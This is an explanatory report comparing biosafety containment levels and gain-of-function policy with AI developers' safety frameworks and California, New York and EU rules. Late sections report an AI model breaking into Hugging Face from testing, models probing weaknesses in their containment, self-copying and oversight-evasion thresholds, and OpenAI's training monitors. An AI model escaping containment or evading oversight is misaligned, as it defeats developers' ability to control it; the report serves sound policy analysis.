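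WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* combines likelihood and consequences in a grid. The assessor rates an exposure or release as unlikely, possible or likely, and its consequences as negligible, moderate or severe. The resulting risk ranges from very low, for an unlikely accident with negligible consequences, to very high, for a likely accident with severe consequences.

The grid also rates both an unlikely accident with severe consequences and a likely accident with negligible ones as medium. "Unlikely" has no numerical definition, so a one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-billion chance could fall in the same box. The grid may still be good enough for deciding whether to buy a safer cabinet. WHO calls it a simplified example and tells institutions to keep using professional judgment.

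An inspector can check much of what a biosafety level requires, such as whether air flows into the room and whether the doors close by themselves. How dangerous the agent is remains a matter of expert judgment. For a familiar disease, experts can draw on decades of medical records, but they have much less evidence when someone has just altered the agent. In its August *Request for Comment* (2026) on a draft policy to replace its guidelines, NIH asked whether risk groups were still a useful starting point, particularly for genetically modified agents, or whether it should use biosafety levels instead.

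### Why WHO moved away from four levels

Earlier editions of the WHO manual described risk groups and biosafety levels together. WHO came to believe this had misled people into thinking that an agent's risk group "directly corresponds to the biosafety level of a laboratory". The 2020 edition bases precautions on the risk assessment instead. Anthropic made a similar move away from fixed levels several years later.

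Under the new approach, every laboratory meets a set of core requirements. If the assessment shows that these leave too much risk, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures" chosen for the particular work. A few very dangerous kinds of work need maximum containment measures. Two laboratories working with the same virus could reasonably choose different heightened measures, so the new approach doesn't simply replace four levels with three.

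WHO (2021) gave COVID-19 as an example when it announced the new edition. People were doing rapid tests outside laboratories, while scientists isolating the live virus needed heightened measures. A single level for the virus would have been too strict for the tests or too lax for work with the live virus. WHO also wanted laboratories with little money to spend it where it would reduce risk most, and noted that molecular tests had replaced much of the riskier work of growing microbes for diagnosis.

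Human error was another reason to consider more than a laboratory's physical design. A review of recent laboratory infections had found that people's actions, not equipment failures, caused most of them. WHO wrote that even the best-engineered laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker". Biosafety levels do include training and working practices, but an inspector can measure airflow more easily than how carefully people work.

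WHO's flexible approach is harder to enforce than fixed levels. An inspector can check whether a laboratory meets BSL-3, but under WHO's approach the inspector has to judge whether the laboratory assessed its own risk sensibly. WHO accepts that results may vary considerably between laboratories and countries.

The United States has kept its four levels, and they still have legal uses. NIH (2026) proposes in its draft guidelines that institutions report any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including a potential exposure. Institutions would not have to estimate the chance of an outbreak to decide whether to report.

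### The gain-of-function dispute

In most laboratory work, the worst plausible accident is a few infections. People who disagree about how likely that is can usually accept the same precautions. Agreement became much harder in 2011, when word spread that two research groups had made H5N1 bird flu pass more easily between mammals.

H5N1 had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to find the genetic changes that might let it spread that way, which could help health agencies watch for a dangerous strain in nature. Biologists call work that gives a microbe new or stronger abilities gain-of-function research. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that a US advisory board asked the groups to hold back publication. Influenza researchers then announced a pause in early 2012, which was planned for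 60 days but lasted more than eight months.

Klotz and Sylvester (2014) report in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that 22 virologists later proposed similar work on another bird flu, H7N9. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for new experiments of this kind, and NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits.

The critics could point to past accidents. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to especially dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, and laboratory-associated SARS outbreaks in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. These accidents show that pathogens escape, but because they caused few deaths in total, they don't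 show how often an escape would become a pandemic.

In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic. They started from four infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years of work at BSL-3, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They assumed a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Under their assumptions about how many people would catch the virus and die, expected deaths were between 2,000 and 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

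The chance of spread after an infection is itself a model estimate. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, simulated infected laboratory workers, their households and their other contacts. In the simulations, 5% to 15% of escapes went undetected. Quarantine and contact tracing contained more than 90% of escapes, but only if each infected person passed the virus to 1.5 others or fewer on average. Researchers have to guess this average for a virus that nobody has ever caught.

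Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two H5N1 groups, responded in 2015 with a much lower estimate. He argued that the average record of BSL-3 laboratories did not apply to his group's facility in Rotterdam, which had additional equipment, trained and vaccinated staff, and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He estimated that an infection there would spread to other people less than once every 33 billion years.

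A figure that low requires treating each precaution as a further reduction in the odds and multiplying the reductions together. The multiplication is valid only if the precautions fail independently, but a tired worker who skips one step may well skip the next, and a manager who neglects maintenance may neglect training too. Fouchier was probably right that the Rotterdam laboratory was safer than average, but no accident record could support a claim about billions of years.

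Gryphon's estimate was closer to the critics'. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports it as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident with this research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. The paper doubles this because Gryphon thought deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents. It then multiplies by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this type and that laboratories elsewhere are equally safe.

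| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Pandemic from one BSL-3 laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% | Past infection rates at BSL-3 apply |
| Fouchier | Infection spreading from the Rotterdam laboratory | Less than 1 in 33 billion | Extra precautions greatly reduce the average rate |
| Gryphon Scientific | Pandemic from accidents in the whole United States | 0.002% to 0.1% | A model of accidents and outbreaks |
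| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Pandemic from accidents and misuse worldwide | 0.016% to 0.8% | Gryphon's range multiplied by eight |

Gryphon's upper figure matches Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but it covers a whole country and theirs covers one laboratory, so Gryphon was less pessimistic than the match suggests. The risk also grows with the number of laboratories and years. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* puts the number of laboratories working on bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals at 14 in 2017. If all 14 continued this work for ten years, the Lipsitch and Inglesby figures would imply between a 1.4% and a 13% chance of at least one pandemic.

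Every value in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is at least three million times Fouchier's figure. By comparison, the worried and unworried groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise on AI differed by a factor of about 160. Biologists had used containment levels for nearly forty years by the time of the H5N1 dispute, and both sides knew that the work took place in BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions. They disagreed about whether those precautions were enough, and knowing the containment level could not resolve that disagreement.

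Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made an argument that depends less on the exact probability. They appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical research drawn up after the Nazi doctors' trial, which they read as allowing researchers to put lives at risk only if the humanitarian benefit is large enough and can't be achieved more safely. If safer studies would teach us as much about flu, even a small chance of a pandemic is hard to defend. Defenders of the research could answer that safer studies would teach us less, and if that is true, it matters again how likely a pandemic is.

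### American policy up to 2026

The government lifted its funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with individual reviews of risky projects. It issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and to write stricter rules.

Those rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. The government will no longer fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if this could seriously harm society. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. A higher biosafety level does not exempt a project, so work that once needed strict containment may now get no federal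 money.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one considers the possible consequences of the research. The government calls this a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The new approach requires someone to judge those consequences instead of looking up a pathogen on a list.

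The policy also reintroduces likelihood without giving a number. Research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and the definition excludes results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". By Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, a 0.01% yearly chance of a pandemic, which most people would call highly unlikely, could mean an expected 2,000 deaths a year from a single laboratory.

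Microbiologists have criticized the ban for its breadth. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. This is close to the original Asilomar position that the work should proceed under suitable containment.

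Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter oversight, isn't satisfied either. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), he warns that the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could prove too lax or too strict. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold under the new rules. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

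## How do AI safety levels work?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was one of the first frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link what a developer's models can do to the safeguards the developer will use. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

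### The levels of 2023

The policy covered catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by an AI model. Some of the danger comes from people using a model, for example to get help with a weapon, and some comes from a developer merely having one, because someone might steal it. Each level therefore had one set of safeguards for storing the model and another for letting people use it. Safe storage mostly means protecting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's supervision.

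| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards for storage | Safeguards for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving bioweapon information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers, and tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, and ways to report problems |
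| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that would probably stop criminals and make theft expensive for states, and tests for signs of ASL-4 | Expert attempts to defeat the safeguards, automatic detection of misuse, and rapid fixes |
| ASL-4 | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

Anthropic put Claude 2, its newest model at the time, at ASL-2 and thought that competing models probably belonged there too.

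A model counted as ASL-3 if it had either of the abilities in the table or could acquire one through further work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. For autonomy, the threshold was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that a model would need to copy itself and gather resources with nobody trying to stop it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not lower its level, since a thief could almost certainly undo that training within the 1% budget. Like a risk group, the level described a hazard. To test the safeguards for use, experts would spend dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help out of the finished product, and Anthropic would release it only if they failed.

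Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of danger in an area such as cyberattacks, might survive and copy itself in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or might greatly speed up a hostile AI program. Nobody had built such a model, whereas the pathogens that biologists handle at BSL-4 already exist. In the policy's announcement, Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3.

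Testers also had to notice a dangerous ability before a model fully acquired it. Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute it worried about. A model just below the warning point could then grow fourfold before the next test and reach only two thirds of the worrying level. If a test triggered a warning and the storage safeguards for the next safety level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

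### The redesign of October 2024

In 2023, Anthropic intended "ASL-3" mainly as the name of a set of safeguards, like a biosafety level, but also called a model ASL-3 if its abilities required those safeguards. Biologists avoid this ambiguity by keeping risk groups separate from biosafety levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced a similar separation between capability thresholds, which were specified abilities that called for stronger safeguards, and ASL Standards, which were the sets of safeguards. Each standard had a security part, for storing the model, and a deployment part, for letting people use it.

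A model reached the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This threshold is based on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Anthropic compared what such people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. It did not publish its detailed list of worrying abilities.

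The other threshold concerned automated AI research. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by speeding up AI progress enough to fit two years of normal progress into one. Anthropic estimated normal progress at about a 35-fold increase in effective compute per year, the product of 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Two years of that is 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

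Separating the lists let Anthropic match the safeguards to the ability. A model above the weapons threshold needed both the security and deployment parts of the ASL-3 Standard. A model above the research threshold needed at least ASL-3 security, but not automatically the deployment part. Safeguards could also vary with the user, much as laboratories vary their precautions for HIV with the work. The general public would get a model with full protections, while vetted users might get one with fewer if monitoring and access controls gave equal assurance.

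Capability thresholds differ from risk groups because a model can be above one threshold and below another, while a virus has a single risk group under a given classification. The numbering also became confusing because a threshold's number did not always match the security level it required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) named the weapons thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 and the research thresholds AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, but a model that reached AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security. People had already wrongly assumed that a risk group required the biosafety level with the same number, and Anthropic's numbering could lead to the same mistake.

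The redesign also changed what Anthropic had to prove. In 2023, a model moved up a level when it triggered a prespecified test. From October 2024, Anthropic had to show that a model was clearly below a capability threshold, or else treat it as if it had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible precaution, but it means an official can't infer from ASL-3 safeguards that a model could help an amateur build a weapon, because Anthropic may only have been unable to show that it couldn't.

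Anthropic relaxed other parts of the scheme. A model's ability to copy itself and survive no longer triggered ASL-3 safeguards. Instead, Anthropic set a checkpoint that called for further tests once a model could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic's changelog describes a change of judgment and cites no experiment like those done before NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules.

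### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced these to High and Critical (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). A High ability significantly worsens an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with a High ability needs safeguards against severe harm before release and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. A model with a Critical ability also needs the full safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

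OpenAI sets these thresholds only for harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as plausible if someone can describe how it would come about, and its probability doesn't have to exceed a set figure. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is close to Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe.

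Google DeepMind first published its framework in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need. The latest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds Tracked Capability Levels for some lesser dangers. One of these covers a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control.

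The table compares the wording of the three companies' main thresholds. Anthropic moved away from its version in 2026.

| Danger | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | CBRN-3: significantly helps people with basic technical training. CBRN-4: substantially helps state programs with moderate resources | High: meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
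| Cyber misuse | No threshold, only continuing assessment | High: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | AI R&D-4: fully automates an entry-level remote researcher. AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerates progress | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Acceleration: has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Automation: can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost |

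NASA and the European centers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 different Torino levels because they applied the same boundary to slightly different numbers. The AI companies don't have a common boundary. Astra, a model that OpenAI was testing in 2026, reached OpenAI's top level for cyber misuse, but under Anthropic's 2025 policy the same abilities would have led only to a case-by-case assessment. An official who hears that two companies' models are both below their thresholds can't conclude that the models are equally safe.

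Some thresholds also depend on more than capability. Google DeepMind's thresholds for biological and cyber misuse refer to expected harm, so someone has to judge how many people would try to misuse the model and how often they would succeed. Two testers could agree on what the model can do and still disagree on whether it has reached the level. OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" help for a novice also requires judgment, but mostly about the model and the novice, which testers can study in an experiment.

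### Agreeing on the response in advance

People often call these rules if-then commitments, because the developer commits to taking stated precautions if a model gains a stated ability. METR has published a template for such policies, and one threshold it suggests is a model enabling someone without technical expertise to develop, acquire or use a chemical or biological weapon. Nobody has to predict when a model will be able to do this. Someone who expects it next year can sign the same commitment as someone who thinks it will never happen and so expects the commitment to involve very little work.

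Suppose a catastrophe requires a model with one particular ability. The probability of the catastrophe is then the probability that such a model arrives, multiplied by the probability that a catastrophe follows if it does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, the worried and unworried groups put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%. Hypothetically, people with those estimates could have reached them as follows.

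| Forecaster | Chance the ability arrives | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Doubts that the ability will arrive | 2% | 6% | 0.12% |
| Doubts that the ability would do much harm | 80% | 0.15% | 0.12% |

If the ability did appear, the forecaster who doubts that it will arrive and the worried forecaster would have estimates of 6% and 25%, and both would probably want strict safeguards. The estimate of the forecaster who doubts the harm would still be more than 160 times lower than the first forecaster's, which gives them no reason to accept an expensive response. An if-then commitment removes the need to agree on whether the ability will arrive, but people still have to agree on how dangerous it would be and which precautions are worth their cost.

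The commitment also means a developer has to build the safeguards before it needs them. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require about 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security and related areas.

A larger weakness is that companies have often not specified what safeguards a higher level would require. When Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the policy in force only briefly described the requirements for ASL-4. Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 security would have to prevent theft by states, and that it planned to add more detail later. This fell short of what it had promised in its 2023 announcement.

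OpenAI had done much the same with its Critical level. Its 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It tightened security and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, but let other work on the model continue.

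Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. The company attributed the pauses to Astra's abilities and to a separate incident in which another model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

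The threshold mattered, since OpenAI interrupted valuable work partly because of a rule it had published 16 months earlier. But OpenAI was still deciding on precautions in the weeks after the model arrived, when a company has the most to lose from strict ones. It also decided for itself whether a partial pause was enough.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. The company still judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, called for structured safety documentation before any of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to release.

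Companies can also change or suspend their commitments. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse dangerous models of its own. A year later, it added that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the danger. Google DeepMind likewise allows itself to consider how well other companies protect similar models. Each company's reasoning is understandable, but if they all follow it, their safeguards could all fall to the level of the least careful company's.

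### How far does the biosafety comparison hold?

A pathogen's properties are fairly stable, so a laboratory that receives a known virus can look up how it spreads and which treatments work. A model's abilities, however, depend on how people use it. Users can write better prompts, connect the model to a search engine or laboratory software, or let it use more computing power on each answer. A model could therefore cross a capability threshold months after its release without any change to its weights.

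The companies try to allow for this. Anthropic required a full reassessment after six months of improvements in these techniques, even if the model hadn't changed. Google DeepMind tries to give models suitable tools and extra computing power during its tests. But testers can't try techniques that nobody has invented yet. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that no one could truly establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

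Pathogens change too. They mutate, and the gain-of-function dispute was about researchers deliberately altering them. A pathogen's risk group also depends partly on the outside world, because a new vaccine can make the pathogen less dangerous without changing it. Similarly, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a model to drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defenses against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available. An asteroid's Torino level can fall after a few more observations, but improving society's defenses enough to lower a model's level is likely to take much longer.

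The comparison is weakest when a company releases a model. Biosafety precautions keep an agent inside a building, where a limited number of trained people handle it, whereas a company may offer its model to millions of strangers. If one person in a million wants to build a weapon, a laboratory with 50 workers probably employs none of them, but a model with 100 million users has about 100. Safeguards that stop each of them 99% of the time would still let one through on average, though that person might fail to build a weapon.

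The safeguards' effectiveness therefore depends on the release condition, meaning whether a company keeps a model for internal use, offers it to vetted customers, opens it to the public or lets anyone download the weights. Google DeepMind treats a small private release as potentially much less risky than a large public one. Downloadable weights are the hardest to safeguard because the developer can't monitor people who run their own copies, and those people can cheaply train the refusals away. Anthropic thought it might be impossible for such a release to pass its ASL-3 tests. The company also can't recall the copies, so releasing the weights is more like letting a pathogen out of the laboratory than working with it inside.

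A model in training is closer to a microbe in a biosafety cabinet. OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet and other systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face during testing, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Microbes escape through accidents and carelessness, but a capable model can also search for weaknesses in its containment and exploit them. Developers therefore need containment that can withstand deliberate attacks by the model as well as human error.

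OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems more strictly and expanding its monitoring. Automated detectors now inspect the internal activity of its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. When the detectors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. An outsider could check this precaution, just as they could check the inward airflow in a BSL-3 laboratory.

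An outside inspector can visit a laboratory and compare it with a published biosafety standard that the laboratory did not write. An AI company following one of these frameworks writes the thresholds itself, decides whether its model has reached them and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The difference is smaller than it may sound, since the American biosafety manual is advisory and a laboratory's biosafety committee usually belongs to the same institution, but a laboratory still can't decide for itself that Ebola is in Risk Group 2.

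Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision about a model's level. The company asked outside experts for advice and planned a yearly independent review of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee provides oversight.

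In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed common rules that would require AI companies to show that their safeguards work before moving past agreed levels of ability. At the first level, the main requirement would be that people can monitor what the system does. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026), a news briefing, notes that the proposal leaves open who would verify this.

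## What have governments adopted?

Britain, California, New York and the European Union have encouraged or required AI developers to decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. None of them has written a common set of hazard levels, so an official who hears that a model has reached level 3 still needs to know which developer's scale is being used.

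### British guidance and the Seoul commitments

The British government took up the general idea about a month after Anthropic published its first levels in September 2023. On October 27, just before hosting the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The guidance covers nine kinds of good practice, starting with "responsible capability scaling". A company would do this by "pre-specifying risk thresholds", committing to particular precautions at each one, and preparing to pause if the precautions weren't ready. The government called this "a new framework for managing frontier AI risk" in a press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and acknowledged that several companies were already using it.

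The guidance was voluntary and let companies set their own thresholds. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared it with Anthropic's policy. The paper praised Anthropic's commitment to pause but noted that the company had not promised to tell a government when a model crossed a threshold, except in an extreme emergency. It also raised the concern that if thresholds compare the danger from AI with existing danger, a company could pick whichever estimate of the existing danger suited it. It called for a government agency or an industry body to write standard thresholds eventually.

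At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate precautions, and not to develop or release a model if the company couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies agreed to seek advice on the thresholds, including from their home governments where appropriate, but they kept the final decision. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU separately agreed to work on identifying when a model's risks would be severe. The following summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no common thresholds.

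Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The frameworks on METR's list from that period measure different things. Microsoft rated each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. Meta's highest threshold depended on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. xAI required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions, such as questions about biological weapons.

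A model that knows how to make a weapon but reliably refuses to explain it could pass xAI's test. Those refusals would not have lowered the model's level under Anthropic's 2023 policy, because someone who stole the model could remove them. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, writes in a foreword to the international report that risk management frameworks worldwide are "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

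### California and New York

California made the voluntary practice a legal duty with SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025 (reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025*). A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a certain size must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Because the legislature wrote "may", a developer can comply with a single threshold and one set of precautions above it.

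The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes California's SB 53 as a flexible framework with requirements "that companies can fill in as they establish best practices". Critics thought an earlier California bill, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, among other things, was too broad.

California does not require any official to decide whether a developer's thresholds are sensible or whether a model has crossed them. The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. It also reports serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, if at all. Legislators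 had dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) copies California's wording on thresholds, including the optional tiers. A few requirements are stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours and describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework.

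New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. The office can write rules and ask for more information, but the law doesn't clearly allow it to replace a company's thresholds with its own.

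New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and breaking the developer's own framework counts as a violation. This lets officials hold companies to their promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises strict safeguards for any model that helps a novice make a weapon, and another promises them only for models that help experts. If both release a model that helps novices and neither applies the safeguards, only the first company has broken its framework.

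The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act has no such ban. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the remaining requirements may still face a challenge, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

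### How likely does a catastrophe have to be?

California and New York define catastrophic risk identically. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
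- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition gives exact figures for severity but none for likelihood. In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could anticipate it, even if it probably won't happen. A risk is material, roughly, if it is large enough to matter. In a 1988 merger case, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A court that read SB 53 this way would weigh something close to expected harm, so a small chance of an enormous disaster could count. But the 1988 case concerned securities law, and courts may read an AI safety law differently.

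In *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this wording with the stricter test in New York's original bill, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If "probable" means more likely than not, neither group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise would have called an existential catastrophe from AI probable, since even the worried group put the chance at 20%. Both groups could have called it foreseeable, since they had discussed it during the exercise.

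Forecasters disagree much less about disasters of the size the two laws cover. On the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought it more likely than not that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. This event doesn't exactly match the laws' definitions, which include only certain causes and also count serious injuries. Still, a developer would have trouble arguing that nobody could foresee such a disaster.

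The legislators avoided the dispute over extinction by choosing a fairly low severity threshold. As a result, a model that might kill 60 people falls into the same category as one that might kill 60 million. Officials can use the definition to identify both as deserving attention, but not to decide which deserves more.

The laws also exclude the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. This resembles the companies' idea of uplift, except that the baseline leaves out other such models. A developer therefore can't excuse a model that explains how to make a weapon by pointing out that a competitor's model explains it too.

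### The European code

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to comply with the act. Independent experts led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

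The code comes closer to requiring hazard levels than either American law. For the main dangers, which include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, a company that signs must set measurable "systemic risk tiers" that are "defined in terms of model capabilities". At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must outline the safeguards it would need there. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, which helps it start work on the safeguards in time.

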